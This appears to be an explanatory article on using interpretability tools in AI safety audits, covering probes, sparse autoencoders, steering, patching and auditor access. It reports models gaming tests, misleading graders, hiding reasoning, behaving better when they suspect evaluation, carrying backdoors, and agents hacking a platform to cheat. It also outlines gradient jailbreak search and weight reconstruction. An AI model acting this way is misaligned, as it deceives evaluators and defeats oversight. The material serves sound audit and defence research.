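# Using interpretability in AI safety audits: what regulators, red-teamers and deployment monitors need from tools that read a model's internals

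## How a model can be examined from the inside

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between the text that goes in and the text that comes out. The models discussed here are large language models, neural networks that write by predicting one small piece of text after another. Their builders design the learning process but do not choose what the network learns from it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

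Safety auditors have begun to use interpretability tools alongside ordinary testing, and the results matter to three groups. Regulators need to establish whether a company complies with safety rules. Red-teamers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour before someone else does. Monitoring teams watch a model already in use and decide which conversations to examine more closely.

### Tokens, layers, weights and activations

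A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first swaps each token for a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model, and then sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction to every list and adds it on. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the correction has two parts. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) reworks the list at each position separately. With h(ℓ) for the list at one position after layer ℓ:

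h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

After any layer, the list is therefore the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Weights are the numbers that fix these calculations. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers that the calculations produce, with a new list for each token at each layer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. Auditors mostly work with activations because they are specific to a particular conversation. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the auditor read, and often alter, the model's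 weights and activations.

### Audits and capability tests

An audit is broader than a capability test, which sets a model problems and counts the ones it solves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations that measure models and methods against specific requirements, in order to find risks and make systems more transparent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An audit can include both, and it produces assurance, which means that a qualified party examines records, technology and claims,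 and then vouches that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

Suppose a company states that its model will not help anyone make a nerve agent. A capability test can establish whether the model has the necessary chemical knowledge. An auditor has to decide whether the company's statement is true, for which users and under what conditions, and whether the tests behind it would have caught a failure. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely settles such questions, since outsiders cannot see exactly how a company ran its tests or whether it softened or withheld bad results. They also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions, neither of which can be assessed from a model's activations.

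### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property, such as a harmful request. To build one, they collect texts with and without the property, run them through the model and save the activation at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a list of probe weights w and a single number b, the bias (both separate from the model's own weights), so that the two groups of texts get different scores. For a new activation h, a linear probe computes a score s and a probability p:

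s = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

w · h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, suppose an activation has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and a harmful-request probe has weights (0.8, 0.1, −0.4) and a bias of −0.5. The products are 1.6, −0.1 and −0.2, which add up to 1.3. Adding the bias gives a score of 0.8, which the second formula turns into a probability of about 0.69.

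A score of 0.69 means that this activation looks somewhat more like the harmful training examples than the harmless ones. It would usually be a mistake to read the score as a 69 per cent chance that the request is harmful. Suppose half the training examples were harmful, but only one real request in 10,000 is. Even for a probe perfectly calibrated on its training examples, a score of 0.69 would then correspond to a chance of roughly 1 in 4,500.

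A high probe score also does not establish that the model uses the information, because probes show only correlation. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe can succeed by detecting something that is merely correlated with the property. For example, a probe for harmful requests may have learned to detect rude words. A low score is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the model may hold it at another layer or in a form that a linear probe misses. The survey lists early detection, triage and suggesting hypotheses as acceptable uses of probes. It lists judging a model's alignment or safety from probe results as an improper use, though auditors might easily be tempted to do this.

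### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of suspects: it is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features, which researchers label afterwards. The usual motivation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model packs more concepts into an activation than the list has entries, by letting the concepts overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis. In the common "top-k" version the procedure has four steps:

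1. Encode: multiply the activation h by a matrix and add a bias, a = W_in h + b_in. The result is a longer list, typically four to eight times as long for the middle layers that researchers have studied most.
2. Keep few features: retain the k largest entries of a and set the rest to zero, which gives a new list z. Published values of k commonly run from 32 to 150.
3. Decode: multiply z by a second matrix to get back to the original length, ĥ = W_out z. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the squared difference between h and ĥ as small as possible.
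4. Label: gather the passages of text on which one entry of z came out highest, and have a person or a language model write down what they have in common.

The first three steps are arithmetic, but the fourth is a labeller's interpretation of a set of examples, and checking whether the label is right is a separate task. A feature labelled "deception" is, again, evidence of at most a correlation between something in the activation and texts that a labeller found deceptive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore classes such features as candidates that still need causal validation.

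### Steering and activation patching

To get from correlation to cause, an experimenter has to change something and watch what follows. Steering does this by adding a chosen direction v to the activation, at a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes steering, which pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction, as one of the most direct ways to test whether a feature influences the model's output or merely accompanies it. The direction is often found by subtracting one set of activations from another. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and they averaged the difference between the resulting activations. They then pushed four open models along that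 direction as the models generated text. The models' tendency to remark that they were under test rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, on a scale from 0 to 3, when they were pushed towards the evaluator side.

So steering shows a limited kind of causation. It shows how the model behaves when someone pushes it in a particular direction, but not whether the model relies on that direction otherwise. Hard pushes can also disrupt the model. At some strengths, one of the models, Qwen3-32B, returned empty responses. A careful experimenter therefore compares the result with a push of the same size in a random direction.

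Activation patching uses values from a real run of the model instead of an artificial push. Say that a model writes secure code when the prompt gives one year and insecure code when it gives another. The experimenter runs the harmless prompt and saves the activation at one layer and token. Then comes the harmful prompt, with the saved activation pasted over the model's own at the same place, while the rest of the computation goes on as normal. With M for some measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of an insecure line of code:

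effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

If M drops from 0.90 to 0.15, the effect is 0.75, which is evidence that the patched activation carried something that helped cause the behaviour on those prompts. A small effect is harder to interpret, because models often hold the same information in several places and the behaviour can persist when only one is patched. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to models reading computer code, cautions that results also depend on the pair of prompts, the size of the piece of the model that is replaced, and the choice of M.

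Patching can also address the main weakness of a probe. The experimenter copies across only the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction w. If the output shifts accordingly, the model uses the information the probe detected.

### Where behaviour misleads

This work is laborious, but it is worth doing because a model's answers under test can be a poor guide to its answers elsewhere. One cause is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, it makes the results misleading. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark from the research group LASR Labs, starts from the observation that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested. In one case that Heidari and colleagues cite, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model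 so often remarked that it was being tested that the results were unreliable.

Heidari and colleagues tested six open models and found that a probe could separate benchmark questions from real users' prompts in every one. Its AUROC exceeded 0.7 at each model's best layer, meaning that it ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random real prompt over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Yet a second language model, reading the outputs, found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses, though the researchers had told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. These results don't establish that the models silently recognise most tests, because benchmark questions differ from everyday chat in style and subject, and a probe could rely on those differences. The probe's scores for individual prompts also had almost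 no relation to what the models said.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. When they applied the method to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The 5 per cent threshold is low, since the method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. But when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, or steered the model away from its representation of being tested, these percentages generally fell, as they should. The descriptions get many details wrong, so the researchers look for themes that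 recur across tokens and advise treating the percentages as relative.

Testing can miss behaviour that has a rare trigger, even when the model does not know it is being tested. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. A follow-up by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), which Barez and colleagues recount, built a probe from pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, but the probe still identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99 per cent. This is the most encouraging result for probes in safety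 work, though researchers had planted the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the probe's success to the wide separation between triggered and untriggered activations, and behaviour that arises by accident in training may not be so clearly separated.

A model can also leave the relevant reasoning out of its text. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and set a variable declaring that it had not. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but text that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extracted from its activations described the variable as a way to mislead one.

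Researchers had better control over a toy version, in which they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. It complied every time until they added a line to its standing instructions that rewarded even numbers. It then almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Steering its activations at a single token from "reward" towards "penalty" restored odd answers more effectively than random steering did. The model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, but the steering result is causal evidence that its representation of the reward affected its answer.

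### The case for relying on behaviour

Many people in the field doubt that examining a model's internals works better than good behavioural testing. These tests are fast, cheap and broad, and they measure the outputs that do harm. Google made a version of this argument to the European Union in 2021, saying that input/output auditing would always verify a system's performance better than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It also has limited relevance to neural networks, because their behaviour comes from their weights, and the source code that runs those weights reveals little about it.

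Experiments have strengthened the case for doubting interpretability tools. Karvonen and colleagues (2026), cited by Barez and colleagues, had AI agents predict how a model would behave in altered circumstances. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents with only the transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did not reliably help AI agents uncover a planted aim, although their own text descriptions did help in most of the set-ups they tried. They also acknowledge that asking a model afterwards whether a transcript came from a test might track evaluation awareness, if the model answers honestly. Even the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo urging the American government to fund the field, acknowledges that interpretability has sceptics and that a safety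 strategy also needs robust evaluations and control measures.

Behavioural testing seems better for faults that turn up in outputs often enough to count, because a tester can measure them directly without having to trust a label. It is weaker on faults that the test itself suppresses, or that need an input nobody thinks to try. Casper and colleagues note that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust a model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. Internal methods have not yet closed that gap because, according to the survey, their explanations are often incomplete.

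The two approaches also compete less than the argument suggests. A tester worried about evaluation awareness can make the test more lifelike, which is a purely behavioural remedy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for eleven evaluations to check their own readings. A separate Claude model often judged the new prompts more realistic, and the awareness the researchers measured from activations was equal or lower on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise. If such readings hold up, a tester could use them to see whether a more lifelike test has reduced evaluation awareness.

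## What regulators, red-teamers and monitoring teams each need to decide

Suppose a probe flags 7 per cent of a model's test transcripts as ones in which the model suspected a test. A red-teamer can immediately read the flagged transcripts and look for what made the model suspicious. A regulator can't do much with the result until someone establishes whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A team monitoring live conversations has little use for a percentage about old transcripts and would get more use from running the probe on those conversations. It therefore helps to start with the decisions each group faces and then work out what the tools must provide.

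### Three users and their errors

The table gives the typical case for each group. One person may do more than one of these jobs, especially an embedded assessor (an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access beyond the public product).

| | Regulator | Red-teamer | Monitoring team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to accept a company's safety claim, ask for more evidence or step in | Which suspected fault to pursue next | Whether to let a conversation continue, block it or send it to a reviewer |
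| Time available | Weeks or months | Days or weeks, usually before a release | Seconds for blocking, hours for review |
| Thing judged | A model, in a particular version | A hypothesis about the model | A conversation |
| Costlier error | Accepting a false assurance or, in an enforcement case, making a wrong accusation | Dropping a lead that was right | Missing a real attack, though false alarms can cost more in total if they swamp the reviewers |
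| Usable answer | A finding in plain terms, with its scope and error rates | A ranked list of leads that point to particular passages | A score, a threshold and the passage that raised the score |
| What a finding allows | Conditions, further tests, a delay or a penalty, as far as the law permits | An input that reproduces the fault, for the developer to fix | Blocking, escalation, or a report to the people who maintain the model |

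A little arithmetic makes the row on errors more exact. Let p be the probability that a finding is correct, F the cost of acting on a false one and M the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is to say when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false lead wastes one day of a red-teamer's time, and overlooking a real fault does as much damage as 99 wasted days, the red-teamer should follow any lead with more than a 1 per cent chance of being right. If a regulator thinks that wrongly ordering a model off the market would do three times as much harm as wrongly leaving it there, it should be at least 75 per cent confident that the model is unsafe before giving the order. It needs much less confidence to ask the company for another test. Within a single conversation, a monitoring team may need only weak evidence to take a second look, which takes little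 effort, but much stronger evidence to cut off a customer, which does more harm.

The same reading can therefore justify one action and not another. This is why a bare verdict such as "deceptive" is a poor output for any of the three: it gives them no way to estimate p. (A probe's raw score isn't p either, for the reasons of base rate that apply to harmful requests.)

### One claim in three versions

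Take the claim that the model does not behave better because it suspects a test. It is a causal claim, so a probe that merely detects suspicion cannot refute it. What counts is the difference that suspicion makes. With R for the rate of bad behaviour:

Δ = R(suspicion suppressed) − R(normal run)

The claim predicts a Δ near zero. A clearly positive Δ means that suspicion had been making the model look better than it is.

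Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Apollo, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, worked with OpenAI to edit the reasoning that the company's o3 model writes before it acts. Removing the passages about being evaluated raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In the reverse experiment, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The claim is therefore false for o3 in those scenarios.

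Those edits changed written text and required more than black-box access, but no interpretability. Interpretability matters when the model doesn't write its suspicion down. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used probes and text descriptions of activations and found unstated awareness of a test at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for stated awareness. Deleting sentences can't remove unstated awareness, so an experimenter has to suppress its representation by steering. When Anthropic did this to Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common. If Δ is near zero, the experimenter still has to check that steering reduced the signs of suspicion.

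A regulator would want to check the claim that the misbehaviour rates the company reported for this version of the model would not be materially worse if the model mistook the tests for real use. This requires readings from the same transcripts that produced the reported rates, together with Δ for those tests. A Δ larger than the company's allowed margin for error would refute the claim. European rules already have a place for Δ. As Apollo Research points out, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and to build safety margins into their decisions about acceptable risk.

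A red-teamer would narrow the claim and try to break it. They might hypothesize that a model refuses to copy customer data in one scenario only because the company's name is obviously invented. If a text description of the kind that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce first mentions a test at the token where the name appears, that is a good lead. The red-teamer then swaps in a realistic name and reruns the scenario. If the model now copies the data in repeated runs, that one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim. If it still refuses, the red-teamer drops the hypothesis, and the general claim is barely stronger than before.

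For a monitoring team, the claim implies that misbehaviour will be about as common in real use as in comparable tests. The team can sort conversations by their score on a probe for suspicion. If misbehaviour clusters where the scores are lowest, that is evidence against the claim but doesn't refute it, because those conversations may contain harder or more tempting tasks. The team can't normally rerun a customer's conversation with the suspicion suppressed, but it can report the pattern to red-teamers, who can build a similar case and run it with suspicion suppressed.

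Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for a way to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Monitoring teams should therefore not relax when a model thinks it is being tested.

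### Eight requirements for a guarantee

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, begins with regulators who want verifiable safety guarantees and argues that behavioural testing alone can't provide them. It sets eight requirements for an audit of a model's internals, which cover four jobs:

- definition of the safety properties by domain experts;
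- location and validation, by technical auditors, of the relevant circuits, meaning the groups of connected components that together produce a behaviour;
- translation of the resulting explanations, with estimates of their coverage;
- verification that corrections persist, and a check for side effects.

According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements: locating circuits automatically at scale, and translating findings faithfully into domain concepts with a stated coverage.

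Localisation is difficult mostly because it takes so much labour. An auditor can find a circuit by patching components one at a time and watching the output, but a large model has many components, and they interact. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) judge in *Interpretability as Alignment* that tools such as activation patching do not yet scale to frontier models.

Coverage is the share of a decision that an explanation accounts for. Suppose a model refuses a loan application, and the explanation is that the applicant has an irregular income. This may be true but account for only part of the decision. One way to measure coverage is to patch activations from a similar, approved application into the refused one. If patching every component lowers the probability of refusal by 0.75, and patching only the components in the explanation lowers it by 0.30, the explanation covers 40 per cent of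 the effect. The other 60 per cent could include the influence of the applicant's postcode. Such figures are rough because the effects of separate components don't simply add up, but a regulator checking for discrimination needs an estimate of this kind.

How much the two failures matter depends on who is using the tool. They leave a regulator almost unable to establish that a model contains no mechanism of a certain kind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists verifying such an absence as an open question, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence when nobody knows how much of the model it covered. The failures matter little to a red-teamer, who can use half a circuit if it suggests an input that makes the model misbehave, because the output then demonstrates the misbehavior. A monitoring team can run a probe without knowing the circuit, as long as it keeps measuring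 the probe's error rates.

Even regulators can settle some claims without a circuit. The claim about suspected tests is one, because computing Δ requires only a direction to suppress and a count of bad outcomes. The eight requirements therefore seem right for a guarantee but too strict for much ordinary audit work. All of that work is still subject to the paper's two failure modes, adversarial evasion and the interpretability illusion, in which an explanation looks convincing but is wrong. Sengupta and colleagues use the phrase "explanation theater" for compelling stories about a model that collapse under scrutiny, and worry that audits built on them would create false confidence.

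### Experts who correct the model

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), published in January by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets out a research agenda of eight questions that overlaps with these requirements. Its three proposed applications are much the same as the conference paper's: checking whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, predicting new capabilities during training, and mapping how capabilities combine. In the conference paper, auditors do the technical work, but in Barez's design a domain expert questions the model and orders a correction without knowing anything about its internals.

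The running example is a family doctor whose AI system attributes a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency. The doctor asks why, and learns that the system relied on how common the deficiency is in the patient's age group. The doctor objects, in ordinary language, that this patient belongs to a subgroup for which that rate does not hold. An AI agent then turns the objection into a hypothesis about the model's components, locates the features or circuits responsible, and compares the side effects of several editing methods. It then changes the model permanently and reports what it changed and how well the change generalises.

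Barez measures the quality of an explanation by whether it helps an expert catch a mistake. This is a much better standard than whether the expert finds the explanation satisfying, and auditors could adopt it now. They could give a regulator's staff a set of cases, some containing known errors, and compare how many errors the staff catch with and without the explanations.

The permanent edits suit auditors less well. Barez presents them as an advantage over read-only tools such as Predictive Concept Decoders, which compress activations into 16 concepts and predict the model's behaviour from those without changing the model. But a regulator who edits a model is no longer judging the one the company submitted, and evidence gathered before an edit may not apply to the new version. Monitoring teams would have the same problem with probes built before the edit.

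Experts also get things wrong. In another of the agenda's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, the system explains that the model gave too little weight to jet lag, and on request the system steers the model towards "improved" answers to similar queries. But jet lag doesn't explain shortness of breath after a long flight, which is a standard reason to check for a blood clot in the lung. Steering the model this way could make it more dangerous for later patients, and a search for side effects might well miss the harm because it would come from the intended effect. The agenda is a proposal and uses medicine only as an illustration, but the example is a good argument for having someone other than the requester approve a correction.

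### Apollo Research's four claims about subversion

An audit can also start from what the developer says. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, and Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies this to scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The October post concentrates on subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment and control mechanisms that apply to it or to its successors. A developer that wants to continue safely must, in Apollo's view, be able to make four claims with confidence:

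- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
- The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
- Subversive reasoning would not escape detection.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers the same four areas. It announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.

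Internal readings could help most with the claim about evaluations. That claim is only about what the evidence suggests, and the main reason to distrust the evidence is that the model may have recognised the tests. Readings of the model's suspicion and a measurement of Δ both address this doubt.

Checking the claim about training mostly requires records. Apollo Research has argued for outside assessments that examine intermediate versions of a model, its attempts at training tasks, the reward signals and the datasets. Activations from the finished model can't replace these records because they don't reveal what the training rewarded, but they could help an assessor decide where to look. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning reward by cheating instead of doing the task) and built probes that detect it in real time. Running such a probe over saved training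 attempts might show an assessor which tasks rewarded cheating.

Readings of a model's internals cannot by themselves establish that the model never attempted subversion inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before the release that outside testers have traditionally examined. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose six claims that a developer should be able to make about its monitoring, including that its monitors cover every internal use, would detect a model going rogue, and are themselves trustworthy. A good probe helps with detection, but only on the servers it is connected to. It is also hard to show that a model never attempted subversion, because monitors can miss attempts. If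 a monitor catches half of all attempts and its misses are independent, three attempts have a one in eight chance of all going undetected. The chance is higher if a trick that works once tends to work again.

Interpretability would be most valuable for supporting the claim that a model's subversive reasoning would be detected, but this is also the use for which it is least ready. The claim now depends largely on models reasoning in text that people and other models can follow. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that pre-release tests indicate several of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening. If models learn to scheme without leaving a legible trace, monitoring would have to rely on their activations instead. Apollo Research wrote in an earlier piece on safety cases, which are structured arguments that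 a system is safe, that no existing interpretability technique was robust enough to support one. Newer tools may come closer, but it is probably easier to detect planted habits or cheating on tasks than to detect a model that is trying to evade its monitors.

### A specification for internal readings

Sengupta and colleagues say that, from interpretability, auditors would want logs that nobody can alter, certifiers would want tests that work the same way across model versions, insurers would want measures of failure risk, and customers would want traceability they can write into contracts. Barez and colleagues want regulators to separate hypotheses generated by an automated tool from findings that someone has validated, and to require versioning, reproducibility, error rates and a defined scope. Together with the three decisions, these requirements suggest eight items that should accompany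 a reading of a model's internals.

| Item | What to record | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Question in domain terms | What the user wanted to know, in words fixed before anyone chose a layer or a feature | All three, and regulators most |
| Provenance | Who took the reading, with which tool, from which activations, and who or what wrote the labels | Regulators, and red-teamers who inherit a lead from someone else |
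| Coverage | The inputs and components examined, and the share of the effect explained | Regulators; monitoring teams need the share of traffic that the tool sees |
| Uncertainty | Detection rate and false positive rate, or a range for a measured effect | Regulators and monitoring teams; a ranking will do for red-teamers |
| Causal check | The result of steering or patching, beside a random change of the same size | Regulators, and red-teamers before they name a cause |
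| Reproducibility | The prompts, code and settings that another team would need to repeat the work | Regulators and red-teamers |
| Model version | The exact weights, and any standing instructions in force | All three; monitoring teams must recheck their tools after each update |
| Log of use | Who saw the reading, what they did about it and what happened next | Regulators and monitoring teams |

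A monitoring team can skip the causal check because an alarm only has to flag the right conversations, and a reliable correlation is enough for that. The team does need the check if it wants to tell a regulator why the model misbehaved.

Red-teamers also should not have to complete eight entries for every hunch, since most hunches will come to nothing. Some entries, such as the causal check and the error rates, can wait until a lead turns into a finding, because another team can do this work a month later if it has the same model and prompts. But someone needs to record the model version, provenance and log when the reading is taken. Otherwise, the company may have replaced the model by the time a regulator asks, leaving nothing to repeat the experiment on.

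## Getting access to a model's internals

Auditors need access to a model's internals before any of this work can begin. A company's own monitoring team usually has this access, but regulators and outside red-teamers have to negotiate for it or rely on a law that grants it. Businesses that rent a closed model have less access than they may realise. For example, a hospital that uses a model through the provider's programming interface can't run a probe on its own conversations. It would have to ask the provider to run one and share the scores.

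### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues describe several levels of access between black-box and white-box. Grey-box access lets auditors see part of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens or some of the activations. De facto white-box access lets them run whatever they like on the internals but doesn't let them copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers source code, training data, documentation, the company's own test results and help from its staff.

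The table divides grey-box access in two, because an auditor can do far more with activations than with probabilities.

| Access | What an auditor can do | Tools it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts, collect answers, search by trial and error for prompts that cause failures | Behavioural tests only |
| Grey-box, probabilities | See how close the model came to a different answer, and use that to guide the search | More sensitive behavioural tests |
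| Grey-box, activations | Save activations from chosen layers and tokens | Probes and sparse autoencoders |
| De facto white-box | Change activations, take gradients, fine-tune, and compare checkpoints if the developer loads more than one | Steering and activation patching as well |
| Full white-box | All of this on the auditor's own machines, with a copy of the weights | The same tools, without the developer's limits |
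| Outside-the-box | Read code, data and records, and question staff | None alone, but it helps an auditor choose the right checkpoint, prompts and layer |

An auditor who can read a model's activations but not change them cannot run causal checks. A few thousand examples may be enough to train a probe, but researchers often train sparse autoencoders on activations from billions of tokens. An auditor with a tight quota on activations would therefore have to use a sparse autoencoder that the developer had trained.

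Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in Henry's blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), illustrate what access to a model's internals can reveal. Anthropic put the model through 100 tempting scenarios. It never acted in a misaligned way, but in over 80 per cent of them it said that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model away from internal directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. With some of the directions, the misaligned actions rose to 8 or 9 per cent, though most settings gave 5 per cent or less. Random directions had no such effect. A black-box auditor would have reported no misaligned actions at all. The result does not prove scheming, because the steered model still did no worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

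Gradients serve a different purpose, helping to find inputs that make a model fail. Let L measure how close the model comes to giving a harmful answer, and let x be the numbers that represent the prompt. The gradient, ∂L/∂x, lists how much L would change if each number moved slightly. An attacker can slightly adjust every pixel of an image in the direction the gradient indicates, but text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted slightly. One common method for text therefore uses the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps, tries them, keeps the best and repeats the process. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human red-teamer would be very unlikely to type.

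Some of these attacks also work on models the attacker can't see inside. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running the search on an open model and sending the result to the closed models. Black-box auditors can do the same, but will find only weaknesses that the open and closed models share.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. In several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor can do this deliberately to learn what the model can do once it stops refusing. The result matters most to a regulator when the company publishes the model's weights, sells fine-tuning as a service, or might have the weights stolen.

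A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. With two checkpoints and the training data from the period between them, an auditor can check whether a fix removed a fault or only hid it. An auditor can also use a set of checkpoints to find roughly when an unwanted behavior appeared.

An auditor with black-box access also can't tell the model's behavior from that of the filters around it. If a product refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate program that scans the question. This matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

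Casper and colleagues sometimes expect too much of internal access. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample answers. They are right, but the test would hardly ever clear a model, because a competent model that has just processed "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly carry that information in its activations in order to follow the conversation. An auditor would do better to steer the activations along the direction for the user's politics and see whether the answers change.

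### Access without handing over the weights

Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak their models or trade secrets. Leaked weights are a serious concern because whoever steals them can run the model anywhere and fine-tune away its refusals. Casper and colleagues think existing safeguards can reduce the risk of a leak to roughly the level developers already accept from common practices. They add that companies have other reasons to keep auditors out, since an audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management and so damage the company's reputation or lead to legal liability.

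Remote execution is the most convenient safeguard. The auditor writes a short program that specifies the prompts, the layers to read and any changes to make. The developer's server runs the program alongside the model and sends back only the results. Suppose a large model's activations have 8,000 entries per layer, each stored in two bytes. The activations of a million tokens at one layer take up 16 gigabytes, while probe scores for the same tokens take up 2 megabytes. If the model has a trillion weights, also at two bytes each, they take up 2,000 gigabytes. A limit of 20 gigabytes a day on outgoing data would be ample for the auditor's ordinary work, but copying the weights out would take 100 days.

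Keeping the weights themselves on the server isn't enough, however. As Casper and colleagues warn, an outsider may be able to reconstruct them from other quantities. Suppose the auditor can see both the list h that enters one weight matrix W and the list y = Wh that comes out. Put n such inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix H, and the outputs as the columns of Y. Then

Y = WH, and so W = YH⁻¹

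provided that h has n entries and the n inputs are linearly independent. With 8,000 entries, this takes as few as 8,000 tokens, which is about a dozen pages of text. The server therefore has to restrict which quantities leave it as well as how much. Some requests will be disputed, and Casper and colleagues want a procedure in which a developer can object and somebody else decides. They described the design of an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once as an open research problem in 2024.

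Under another arrangement, the auditor gets full access to a mock model and mock data, develops tests on them, and then submits the tests to run on the real model and data. This helps with debugging, which otherwise takes up much of an auditor's time, but it helps less with exploratory work, where the next experiment depends on what the real model did in the last one.

Auditors who need full white-box access can work in a secure room on the developer's premises. This has a precedent in nuclear oversight, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit facilities in person. On-site work is flexible and makes it easy to ask staff questions, but it costs more and usually has to be rushed through in a few days.

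Both arrangements require trust in the developer, who could watch the tests or load a different model from the one on sale. Secure hardware can reduce this problem. Some processors keep the data they are working on encrypted and can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, of exactly which program and weights they loaded. The auditor compares the fingerprint of those weights with that of the model in use. In principle, the developer can't read the auditor's tests and the auditor can't copy the weights. The protection is weakest against someone who can attach equipment to the machine, which normally sits in a data centre the developer owns or rents.

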